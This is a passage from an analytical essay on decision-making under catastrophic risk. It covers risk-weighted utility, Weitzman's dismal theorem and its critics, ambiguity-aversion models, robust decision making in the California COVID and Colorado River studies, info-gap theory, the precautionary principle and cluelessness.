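The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps utilities but changes the weight given to probabilities. For a gamble that gives a gain with probability p and nothing otherwise, she multiplies the utility of the gain by r(p) instead of p. If r(p) = p², for example, a 1 in 8 chance of gaining 8 units is worth 8/64, or 0.125, compared with an expected value of 1.

This reduces the weight given to long shots but does not eliminate it. Each of the devil's trades now multiplies the weight by 0.999², or about 0.998, and still multiplies the prize by ten, so the person should accept them all. A one-in-a-million prize has to be a trillion times as good as the sure option, instead of a million times. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that the theory remains reckless unless utility also has a ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Buchak must also ignore probabilities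 below some point to avoid the St Petersburg paradox. Critics add that a clever opponent can exploit people who follow the theory.

For disasters, the theory works in the opposite direction. The general method starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If a disaster with loss L has probability q, and nothing happens otherwise, the value is

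−L + (1 − q)² × L = −L × [1 − (1 − q)²] ≈ −2qL

when q is small. The disaster counts about twice as much as it would under expected value. By the same formula, cutting the chance of human extinction from 5% to 4.9% is worth as much as saving 15.8 million lives for certain, compared with 8.3 million under expected value. Someone who adopts risk weighting to escape Pascal's mugger will therefore care more about small risks of catastrophe than before.

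### When the probabilities are not tiny

The philosopher Huw Price defends a rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) considers the objection that the rule would prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed that it risked a large enough disaster, which is Pascal's mugging again. He accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but argues that it isn't really relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

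The forecasts support him. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, a rate Price suggests as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even the sceptical superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That is 38,000 times the aviation rate and 38 times Buffon's threshold. It amounts to about 32 million expected deaths among people now alive, so someone who rejects fanaticism can still take a risk of that size seriously.

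A claimed probability can still be wrong. When researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of a percentage, the median answer was low enough to put AI risk much closer to the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

Price's point also concerns the size of the risk, which is different from how much one action can reduce it. A law that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference, and people often accept odds like that. A gift that lowered it by 1 in 10 billion would be much closer to Wilkinson's positronium example. But a million such gifts would together lower it by 1 in 10,000, so ignoring each one because its effect is tiny would repeat the mistake of the agency that assessed its laboratories one at a time.

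## Cost-benefit analysis when the expected loss is infinite

Governments usually judge a safety measure by cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected benefits and subtracts the costs. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that for some disasters this sum may have no finite answer, a result he called the dismal theorem. The theorem requires only ordinary statistics and a standard economic measure of wellbeing, unlike Pascal's mugging, which relies on a mugger's extravagant promises.

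### From limited data to an infinite price

Let C be average consumption about two centuries from now, as a share of today's. Marginal utility is the value of one extra unit of consumption, and economists often assume it equals C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Ignoring any discount for time, the expected value of C^(−η) is how much consumption people today should give up for each unit of a small, guaranteed increase in future consumption.

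If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, this price is finite. But analysts have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data. Averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into Student's t, which has fatter tails. With ten observations, the chance of a result six standard deviations below the mean rises from about 1 in a billion to about 1 in 15,000.

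The price then depends on whether marginal utility rises faster than probability falls as losses get larger. Suppose the chance that consumption halves at least h times is proportional to h^(−50). Going from 10 halvings to 20 makes the outcome 10^15 times less likely and raises marginal utility only a millionfold. Going from 100 halvings to 200 reduces the probability by the same factor but raises marginal utility 10^60 times. Marginal utility eventually rises faster than probability falls, so its expected value is infinite. More data raise the exponent above 50, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite.

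After 100 halvings, however, a person would have less than one atom of food a year, so the infinite expected loss comes entirely from outcomes that nobody could survive.

Weitzman's evidence that the tail matters came from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. He took 22 studies cited in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and read them as giving a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. He then allowed for the further greenhouse gases that warming releases from soils and permafrost. Sensitivity is roughly 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks, so a small increase in g raises sensitivity sharply when g is already close to 1. Adding 0.067 to g raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. Weitzman settled on a 5% chance of at least 10 °C and a 1% chance of at least 20 °C, which he called "unbelievably crude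 ballpark estimates".

### The floor sets the answer

A toy version shows what happens when an analyst removes the infinity by ignoring outcomes below some floor. Let C be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let marginal utility be C^(−2). Counting only outcomes above a floor D, the expected marginal utility is

∫ C^(−2) dC from D to 1 = 1/D − 1.

A floor of 1% gives 99, and a floor of 0.01% gives 9,999. Outcomes between the two floors have a probability of just under 1% but account for 99% of the larger figure. Data are little help in choosing the floor, because only about one observation in 10,000 would fall below 0.01%.

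Weitzman tied the floor to the value people place on survival. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, economists say that the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Let λ be a value of this kind, measured as a multiple of one person's consumption. When η is 2, Weitzman's formula for the floor is

D = 1/(1 + λ).

A floor of 1% therefore implies a λ of 99, and a floor of 0.01% implies a λ of 9,999. These are the two answers above, so the toy calculation only returns the value of survival that the analyst put in. Weitzman suggests a λ of about 100 for an individual life. He thinks the figure for civilization, or for life on Earth, must be much higher, but nobody knows how much.

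The value of survival, λ, matters even without a fat tail. If a catastrophe that ends everything has a known probability q, and η is 2, the share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk is qλ/(1 + qλ). The table uses q = 0.5%.

| Value of survival, λ | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The third row is Weitzman's own example. Two analysts who agree completely about the danger could recommend budgets of 5% and 98%. Any cost-benefit study of extinction relies on such a value, stated or not.

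### Paying an infinite price without spending everything

An infinite price for the first unit of protection does not mean that society should spend all it has. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits this point to several earlier critics. In the toy example, suppose people can set aside a share a of today's consumption and be certain of having it later. The expected marginal utility in the future falls from infinity to 1/[a(1 + a)]. They should keep saving until this equals marginal utility today:

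1/[a(1 + a)] = 1/(1 − a)², so a = 1/3.

Saving a third of all consumption would be an enormous sacrifice, but the amount is finite, even without a floor. Weitzman also denied that his theorem implied that society should spend 100% of consumption on the climate.

Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee extra consumption in the worst futures. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely, but may leave a fat tail in place. Suppose that at high temperatures consumption is inversely proportional to the square of the warming T, and that η is 2. The expected loss is then finite only if the probability density of T falls faster than T^(−3). One well-known model of climate sensitivity has a density that falls as T^(−2). If every policy leaves such a tail, they all have infinite expected losses, and cost-benefit analysis cannot rank them in the usual way.

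Physics may limit how much warming can happen by any given date, because the climate takes longer to respond when its sensitivity is high. Millner accepts this but doubts that it limits the damage. The usual damage formulas imply that people would still be consuming something even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at a lower temperature that the climate could reach, the expected loss is again infinite.

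### Special assumptions, and learning in time

William Nordhaus (2010) argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem depends on special assumptions, including that marginal utility has no upper limit. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society with such a utility function would pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. This is another example of fanaticism, and Nordhaus is right that no real society behaves this way.

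The tail must also be fat enough for the assumed risk aversion. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its starting level is proportional to c^k, the expected marginal utility is infinite only when η is at least k. (In the toy example, k is 1 and η is 2.) Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, getting about 4.2 for declines of more than roughly 15% and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough, because a k of 3 would require an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

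That conclusion is too strong. Nordhaus's condition adds 1 to an exponent that already describes the cumulative probability, so an η of 3 would be enough. For the most extreme declines, 2.4 would be enough. Common estimates of η range from 1.5 to 4. These records also describe national collapses that happened while the rest of the world still functioned, so they are weak evidence about a global collapse.

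Nordhaus is more convincing about the climate figures. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, which gives a small, noisy study as much influence as a large, precise one. Nordhaus also used an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years to argue that climate sensitivity cannot exceed about 12 °C. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument by saying that a limit on warming does not limit the harm, because nobody knows what such temperatures would do. Nordhaus's own climate model gives a 19% loss of consumption at 10 °C of warming, whereas another simple formula gives 91%.

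People may also learn about a danger in time to prevent it. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus (2011) argues in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the right level of spending depends partly on whether society can apply new knowledge to prevention. Waiting to learn more works well for asteroids, which astronomers can track for years before a possible impact. Weitzman doubted that it would work as well for the climate, which takes centuries to respond fully to emissions, so the warning might come after the damage had become unavoidable. But he acknowledged that acting early also has an irreversible cost if the investment turns out to be unnecessary. A fast-spreading epidemic would leave much less time to learn than an asteroid or climate change.

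### Thin tails can justify strong action too

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) caps marginal utility and examines how much the shape of the tail then matters. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. Warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level, η is 2, and marginal utility stops rising once warming reaches a chosen point. The table applies his formulas.

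| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption left at that point | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100 °C | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | – | 13 | infinite |

With a limit at 5 °C, the case for cutting emissions is stronger under the thin tail, because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine how much to spend. If people can reduce a significant chance of a near-existential disaster, they should do so whatever the shape of the tail.

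The same figures also support Weitzman, because raising the limit from 10 °C to 100 °C hardly changes the thin-tailed answer but multiplies the fat-tailed one by five. Strong action can be justified even with a thin tail, but the answer depends this heavily on the analyst's choice of limit only when the tail is fat.

### How bad is the end of civilization?

Millner examined objections to the theorem's relevance, its fat tails and its utility function, and found that only the objections to the utility function held up. He suggests a function in which people become less averse to proportional losses as consumption nears zero, which keeps marginal utility finite. One parameter sets how soon this happens. In his example, raising it from 0.001 to 1 lowers the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further makes little difference. That stability is not a reason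 to think a value above 1 is correct, and anyone who chooses one still has to defend it as a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be.

Surveys of what people would pay cannot fully settle that judgement. Millner shows that even if how bad an outcome can be is limited for each person, it may be unlimited for society as a whole, because a tiny minority who are extremely averse to risk can dominate the sum. This result requires that risk aversion have no upper limit across the population, which seems unrealistic, but a milder version could still make the total very sensitive to a few people.

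The usual formula also tracks the utility of the average person and ignores how many people are alive, which makes it poorly suited to assessing a disaster that might kill everyone. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which takes each living person's utility, subtracts a fixed amount that represents a life just good enough to be worth adding, and sums the results. As consumption nears zero, so does the population, so fewer people contribute to the loss and the total will probably be finite. The loss from extinction is then the value of the good lives that people would otherwise have lived, which may be huge but which analysts can at least debate openly.

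Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. He had already conceded in 2009 that a bound would easily remove the infinity, but argued that the result would then depend on the bound. His critics have shown that the infinity comes from an unrealistic utility function, but they have not found a way to value survival from data alone, so his warning about false precision still applies.

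### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman thought about half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems, might be comparable to climate change in their worst cases. Society cannot pay nearly everything it has to avert each of them. In Pindyck's milder example, people would pay 10% of GDP to avert any one of 12 catastrophes if it were the only threat. Averting all 12 at that price would cost 120% of GDP.

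Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when it is applied to several potential catastrophes one at a time. Even if the benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds the cost, averting them all may be a mistake. They develop a rule for choosing which to avert.

An invented example, using Weitzman's utility function with η at 2 and λ at 100, shows why. Each of 12 dangers has a 1 in 900 chance of ending civilization. By the earlier formula, removing any one of them alone is worth up to 10% of consumption. A project to remove each one costs 8%, so all 12 projects pass when tested separately. But each project leaves society poorer, so giving up the next 8% reduces utility more.

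| Project | Consumption left after paying | Utility lost by paying | Utility gained in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| Second | 84% | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| Third | 76% | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Twelfth | 4% | 16.7 | 0.103 |

The best choice is to avert two of the 12 dangers. Averting all 12 would be much worse than averting none, because it would cut everyone's consumption to 4% of its former level.

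Pindyck notes an opposing effect, since other catastrophes may leave people poorer in future and so make preventing a further loss more valuable. He expects the strain on the budget to outweigh this unless there are only a few dangers. The strain hardly matters for cheap projects, though. If each of the 12 cost 0.1% of consumption, paying for the last would hurt only about 2% more than paying for the first, and society should fund them all. Judging projects one at a time is therefore reasonable for small programmes but not for those that take a large share of the economy.

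### A recent estimate for all human-made risks

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural catastrophic risks over the next 100 years. It uses expert opinion to narrow the range of possible risk levels and finds substantial benefits across much of that range.

The study counts expected years of human life and weights rich and poor people's years equally, so it has no marginal utility that could rise to infinity. The value it places on survival depends instead on the discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of one today. At zero, the study's main assumption, it counts in full. The study defends zero on ethical grounds and also tests positive and negative rates. Stating the choice of rate openly is better than hiding it in a floor, but the choice still strongly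 affects the answer.

Its assumption that natural risks are about one in a billion a year is harder to defend. That figure is based partly on Tegmark and Bostrom's bound, which applies to events that would sterilize the whole planet, and people could die out from much less. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of natural extinction about 500 times higher.

The 2025 study also reports that Shulman and Thornley (2025) defend standard cost-benefit analysis and think it already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Graham and colleagues (2025) estimate the loss to Australia at about $4.45 billion from pandemic risk and $3.58 billion from the risk of nuclear war. Most such studies consider a single danger, and most models treat dangers as independent. Combining all human-made risks, as the 2025 study does, avoids adding up separate estimates that may not be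 compatible. But a government with a limited budget also needs to know what each programme would cost and which combination to choose, and it can't work that out from the total benefit alone.

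## Choosing without reliable probabilities

A government may know exactly what a precaution would cost but have no reliable probability for the disaster it would prevent. Suppose the government can spend $1 billion on a vaccine that would completely prevent an epidemic costing $1 trillion. Without the vaccine, the expected loss is $1 trillion times the probability of the epidemic, so the vaccine is worth buying if that probability is above 1 in 1,000. But the government's advisers can say only that the probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $10 billion, which does not settle whether to spend the $1 billion.

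Such wide ranges are realistic. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed a hundredfold. Using the middle of the range does not settle the decision, because different ways of calculating it give different answers. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200 and the expected loss is 5, so the government should buy. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 3,200, which gives an expected loss of 0.3, so the government should not buy. Ignoring small probabilities does not settle it either, since Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 falls inside the range.

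### Ellsberg's urns

People treat unknown odds differently from known ones, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each containing 100 balls, each red or black. The first urn has an unknown mixture, and the second has exactly 50 of each colour. A player who draws the colour they bet on wins $100.

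Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the second urn, which is half red and half black, rather than the first, whose mix is unknown. No single probability of drawing red from the first urn can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers the second urn for a bet on red seems to think that the first has less than a 50% chance of giving red. The first urn's chance of giving black must then be above 50%, so they should prefer it for a bet on black. Knight had considered the same comparison and assumed that people would treat the unknown urn as an even chance.

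Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what troubles people about the first urn. It is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that rational people act on definite probabilities, was among those who kept to their choices after thinking them over.

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, review many later experiments that found the same pattern in students, executives and actuaries. For losses, ambiguity aversion is strongest when the chance of loss is small, as it usually is with catastrophes. One experiment with real losses found more aversion when participants' liability was unlimited. When the chance of a gain is small, many people prefer the ambiguous bet, perhaps because they hope the true odds are better.

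The decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought this aversion irrational, because a player can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which guarantees a 50% chance of winning from either urn. Brewer, another early commentator, pointed out that this works only if the player is free to bet on either colour. A government cannot toss a coin to decide whether it will gain or lose from an epidemic, so Raiffa's argument is weaker for disasters than for urns.

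### Sets of probabilities

One way to represent ambiguity is to replace the single probability with the set of all probabilities that seem reasonable. For the vaccine, this is the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares two ways of choosing with such a set. Under the first, a choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. Neither buying the vaccine nor declining it meets that standard, because buying is better at the top of the range and worse at the bottom.

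The other way is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived from a list of axioms. The value of an option f is

min E_P[u(f)] over all P in C,

where C is the set of probabilities, u is utility and E_P is the expectation under probability P. The person works out the lowest expected utility each option could have and picks the option for which this is highest. If the chance of red in Ellsberg's first urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour counts as a 40% chance, so the known 50% is better.

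Gilboa and Schmeidler's main new axioms concern mixtures of options. Under the first, someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since mixing can cancel the uncertainty. Under the second, mixing each of two options with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, never changes which one a person prefers.

The highest expected loss in the range is 10 without the vaccine, and the loss is always 1 with it, so under maxmin the government buys. But maxmin uses only the highest probability in the range. If one adviser persuades the others to raise that upper limit to 1 in 10, the most the government would pay rises from 10 to 100, even if everyone still considers a probability of 1 in 10 far-fetched.

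Two variants give some weight to the rest of the range. The first, α-maxmin, gives weight α to the worst expected value and the remaining weight to the best. The government then buys if α is above about 10%. Machina and Siniscalchi caution that α does not cleanly measure someone's dislike of ambiguity, because a different α with a different set of probabilities can produce the same choices. The second, Ellsberg's proposal, splits the weight between a best estimate and the worst case. If the best estimate is 1 in 10,000, the government buys unless it gives that estimate more than 91% of the weight.

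### Regret and smooth ambiguity aversion

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the option that would have been best if the true probability were known. If the government goes without the vaccine and the probability is 1 in 100, its regret is 10 − 1 = 9. If it buys the vaccine and the probability is 1 in 100,000, its regret is only 0.99, so under this rule it buys.

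Minimax regret is less one-sided than maxmin. Suppose the upper limit on the probability were 1.5 in 1,000. The highest expected loss without the vaccine would be 1.5, so the government would still buy it under maxmin. But the largest regret would be 0.5 from going without the vaccine and 0.99 from buying it, so the government would not buy it under minimax regret.

The regret rule's weakness is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. If the limit stays at 1.5 in 1,000 but the government can also buy an insurance policy that costs 3 and pays 4,000 if the epidemic strikes, the largest regrets become 3.0 for doing nothing, 2.5 for the vaccine and 2.96 for the insurance. The government now buys the vaccine, although nothing about the vaccine or the epidemic has changed.

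Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, avoid relying on the ends of the range. They give an option the value

E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

Here π is a possible probability, μ measures how plausible each π is, and φ is an increasing function whose curvature represents the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ curves so that high expected losses count more than proportionally, the person is averse to ambiguity.

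Suppose the government gives 95% weight to 1 in 100,000 and 5% to 1 in 100. The average expected loss is 0.51, so by expected value it should not buy. If it squares each expected loss before averaging, the result is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 10² ≈ 5.0,

compared with 1² = 1 for the vaccine, so it buys. The doubt about the odds has raised the most it would pay from 0.51 to √5, or about 2.2.

This model separates what people believe about the odds from how much they dislike not knowing them. But it requires assigning weights to the possible probabilities, and a government that cannot choose one probability may find it just as hard to choose the weights. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a special case in which the person believes data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for repeated draws from an urn, but much less so for a disaster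 that can happen only once.

### When the precaution can cause the disaster

Now suppose that the vaccine is no longer perfectly safe, because making it requires growing live virus, which might escape and cause an epidemic just as costly. The chance of escape is also uncertain, with a lower limit of 1 in 100,000. The table shows the figures that each rule compares, first for buying the vaccine and then for going without it. In the second and third rows, the upper limit of each risk has 5% weight and the lower limit has 95%, and the two risks are assumed to be independent.

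| Rule | Safe vaccine | Escape risk up to 1 in 1,000 | Escape risk up to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every probability must agree | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Expected value | Refuse (1 and 0.5) | Refuse (1.1 and 0.5) | Refuse (1.5 and 0.5) |
| Smooth, with squared losses | Buy (1 and 5.0) | Buy (1.2 and 5.0) | Refuse (7.0 and 5.0) |
| Maxmin | Buy (1 and 10) | Buy (2 and 10) | Refuse (11 and 10) |
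| Minimax regret | Buy (1 and 9) | Buy (2 and 9) | Refuse (11 and 9) |
| Worst outcome, ignoring probabilities | Buy (1 and 1,000) | Refuse (1,001 and 1,000) | Refuse (1,001 and 1,000) |

Refusing in the last column is sensible, since the vaccine may be as dangerous as the disease and also costs money. The bottom row is harder to defend, because someone who considers only the worst outcome would refuse the vaccine even if the chance of escape were one in a trillion. Ignoring probabilities seems cautious only when one of the options is completely safe.

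### Robust decision making

Real decisions usually involve many unknowns and many possible plans. Robust decision making, a method associated with the research organization RAND, looks for a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures instead of the best plan for one forecast. Analysts first agree with decision-makers on the goals, the available actions and the main uncertainties. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes how a computer then simulates each plan in a large number of futures, and how analysts search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. They revise the plans and test them again until the decision-makers settle on one.

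Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 in *Reopening California* (2021). Early in 2021, California was tightening and relaxing restrictions according to fixed thresholds for new cases. Nobody knew how well vaccines would prevent transmission, how many people would accept them, how long immunity would last or how far new variants would spread. The researchers drew 200 combinations of these unknowns and paired each with 100 versions of their epidemic model that fitted past data, which gave 20,000 futures. They tested 78 plans in every future, a total of 1.56 million tests.

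Each plan's level of caution set how strongly restrictions responded to infections. The researchers calculated each plan's regret in every future, separately for deaths and for days of restrictions, and ranked the plans by their 75th-percentile regret. A 75th-percentile regret of 12 deaths, for example, means that in three-quarters of the futures the plan led to at most 12 more deaths per 100,000 people than the best plan for that future.

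| Plan | Regret, deaths per 100,000 | Regret, days of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Caution fixed at 6 | 12 | 238 |
| Starts at 6, halved on 10 March 2021 | 24 | 211 |
| Starts at 12, halved on 4 July 2021 | 6 | 240 |
| Starts at 24, halved on 10 March 2021 | 4 | 229 |

The first row is roughly comparable to California's original thresholds. Relaxing that plan early doubled the regret in deaths. Starting twice as cautiously and relaxing in July halved it but added two days of restrictions. Starting even more strictly and relaxing in March did better than the fixed plan on both measures, so by this analysis nobody should prefer the fixed plan, whatever weight they give to deaths and restrictions.

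This result is useful and required no agreed probabilities, but all 20,000 futures come from the same basic model. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues say that the disadvantage of fixed thresholds follows from the model's structure. If that structure is wrong, running the model more than a million times will not reveal the mistake.

A recent study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to much of the American south-west, shows the search for failures more clearly. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that the agency avoided the usual risk percentages because they can change greatly depending on which river flows are assumed. The agency combined 400 possible sequences of flows with three starting reservoir levels, and simulated each management plan in all 1,200 futures. An algorithm then looked for the feature of the flows that best separated a plan's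 successes from its failures.

Under one plan, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet above sea level if flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. That level is close to the point at which its dam can no longer generate power. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials therefore only have to judge whether the coming decades will be wetter than the recent past, instead of estimating a probability for every possible climate.

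Finding where plans fail does not guarantee that any of them will succeed. *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) acknowledges that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilize the reservoirs. In August, the Interior Department (2026) issued operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only, within a ten-year framework that leaves a broad range of options for later.

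### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for cases in which people have a best guess but do not know how wrong it could be. The analyst sets a minimum requirement and then works out, for each plan, how far the truth could be from the guess, in any direction, before the plan might fail to meet that requirement. The plan that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

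Suppose the government's best guess for the probability of the epidemic is 1 in 10,000, and it requires an expected loss of no more than 2. Without the vaccine, it meets this requirement as long as the probability is no higher than 1 in 500, which is 20 times the guess. With a safe vaccine, the loss is 1 whatever the probability, so the government meets the requirement in every case and buys the vaccine. If it instead required an expected loss of at most 0.5, the vaccine would fail at any probability because its loss is 1. Going without the vaccine would meet the requirement at probabilities up to five times the guess, so the government would not buy it. The decision can therefore depend on the requirement, which needs its own justification.

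The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory is a form of worst-case analysis that searches only near the best guess. Suppose plan A fails if the true probability is between two and three times the guess, but works otherwise. Plan B works up to five times the guess and fails above that. By info-gap reasoning, B is more robust because its nearest failure is further from the guess. But if the guess could be wrong by a factor of 100, A looks much safer.

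Ben-Haim responds that an analyst may be unable to say how wrong the guess could be, and that info-gap theory, unlike maxmin, does not require a limit on the error. That is an advantage when nobody can defend a limit, but the government still needs some idea of how bad its guess might be to decide whether a 20-fold margin is enough. Sniedovich's objection seems right for the problems the theory is supposed to handle, where the guess deserves little trust. The method is reasonable for small errors around a good estimate.

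### The precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is unsuitable for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible and total harm. They would require anyone proposing an action that might cause ruin on a global scale to show that it is safe, but they accept ordinary risk management for local harms, however large. They therefore apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread harm through ecosystems, but not to small-scale nuclear power.

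Their main argument is that a small risk of ruin accumulates when it is repeated. A 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each time becomes a chance of over 99% after 5,000 repetitions. Gains from earlier rounds cannot compensate, because nobody is left to enjoy them.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk does not fall. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2%. The arithmetic also does not identify which technologies could cause ruin. Many biologists would dispute the claim about modified crops, and the principle shifts the burden of proof before anyone has settled that dispute.

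The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. Banning genetically modified crops might prevent ecological harm, but it might also deprive poor people of cheaper or more nutritious food. If the principle forbids any action that might cause harm, it forbids both the crops and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He accepts a narrower principle against catastrophe when nobody can assign probabilities, provided that people also consider the costs and dangers of the precaution.

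Limiting the principle to ruin, as Taleb and colleagues do, answers much of this objection, because a government then need not give a small expense the same weight as a risk to humanity. But the problem remains when both choices carry a catastrophic risk, as in the last two columns of the vaccine table. Baum gives two real examples: nuclear power reduces the risk from global warming but can help weapons spread to more countries, and restricting advanced AI might prevent a disaster but could also delay technologies that would reduce other catastrophic risks. The principle then does not settle who should bear the burden of proof, so people still have to compare the risks.

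### Cluelessness about the long run

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers side effects that are less specific than those discussed so far and almost impossible to foresee. Helping someone across a road slightly delays other people, which may change when they conceive children and so who is born. Over centuries, the consequences could far outweigh the benefit of the help.

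Greaves thinks this case is fairly harmless. As far as anyone can tell, the unforeseen consequences are as likely to be better as worse, so they cancel in expectation. She finds it harder to dismiss cases with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Distributing bed nets saves children from malaria, for example, but it may also change the size of the population, with lasting effects that could be good or bad. People may then have a set of probabilities for the overall result rather than a single one.

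In the vaccine example, suppose the long-run effects of buying could be anything from a benefit of 20 to a harm of 20. These effects could outweigh the vaccine's direct expected saving, which is at most 9. Maxmin's answer then depends on which option the analyst assigns these effects to, even though the possible differences between the two options are the same either way. If the analyst counts the effects as consequences of buying, the worst cases are losses of 21 for buying and 10 for going without, so the government refuses. If the analyst takes buying as the baseline and counts them as consequences of going without, the worst cases are losses of 1 for buying and 30 for going without, so the government buys.

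One response is to favour actions whose long-run effects are easier to predict, such as preventing human extinction, because extinction is permanent. But whether survival is good in the long run depends on what future lives are like, and someone who has no idea what they will be like still can't tell whether preventing extinction is good in the long run.

### Scenarios, limits and values

Every method in this section still needs a list of things that might happen. In scenario planning, a group usually writes three to five very different descriptions of the future and looks for plans that cope with all of them. Cooke, in an introduction to risk methods, notes that this can reveal dangers a forecast would miss. But researchers have rarely tested how well such methods work, and a small group of similar experts tends to produce scenarios that reflect its own biases. Cooke also quotes the economist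 Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Simulating thousands of futures does not remove this limit, because a computer varies only the factors someone has put into the model.

The range allowed for each of those factors matters as much as which factors are included. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports criticism that the government's flow estimates do not allow for enough future scarcity. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* points out that spreading simulated futures evenly and varying each factor independently are assumptions that can change which policies look most robust. A plan that works in 75% of simulated futures does not have a 75% chance of working, and treating the two as equal would bring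 back the single probability that the method was meant to avoid.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as failure. The Colorado study required more than 100 analyses covering 17 kinds of resource, and outside experts helped set many of the targets. The California study's results ruled out the plan with fixed thresholds because another plan was better on both measures, but they could not settle the choice between plans that were each better on one. The plan that started at a caution of 6 and cut it by 90% in March 2021 had a regret of 71 deaths per 100,000 and 112 days of restrictions, compared with 4 deaths per 100,000 and 229 days for the strict plan relaxed in March. In a state of 39 million people, the difference is about 26,000 deaths, and no set of probabilities can determine whether 117 fewer days of restrictions would be worth that.
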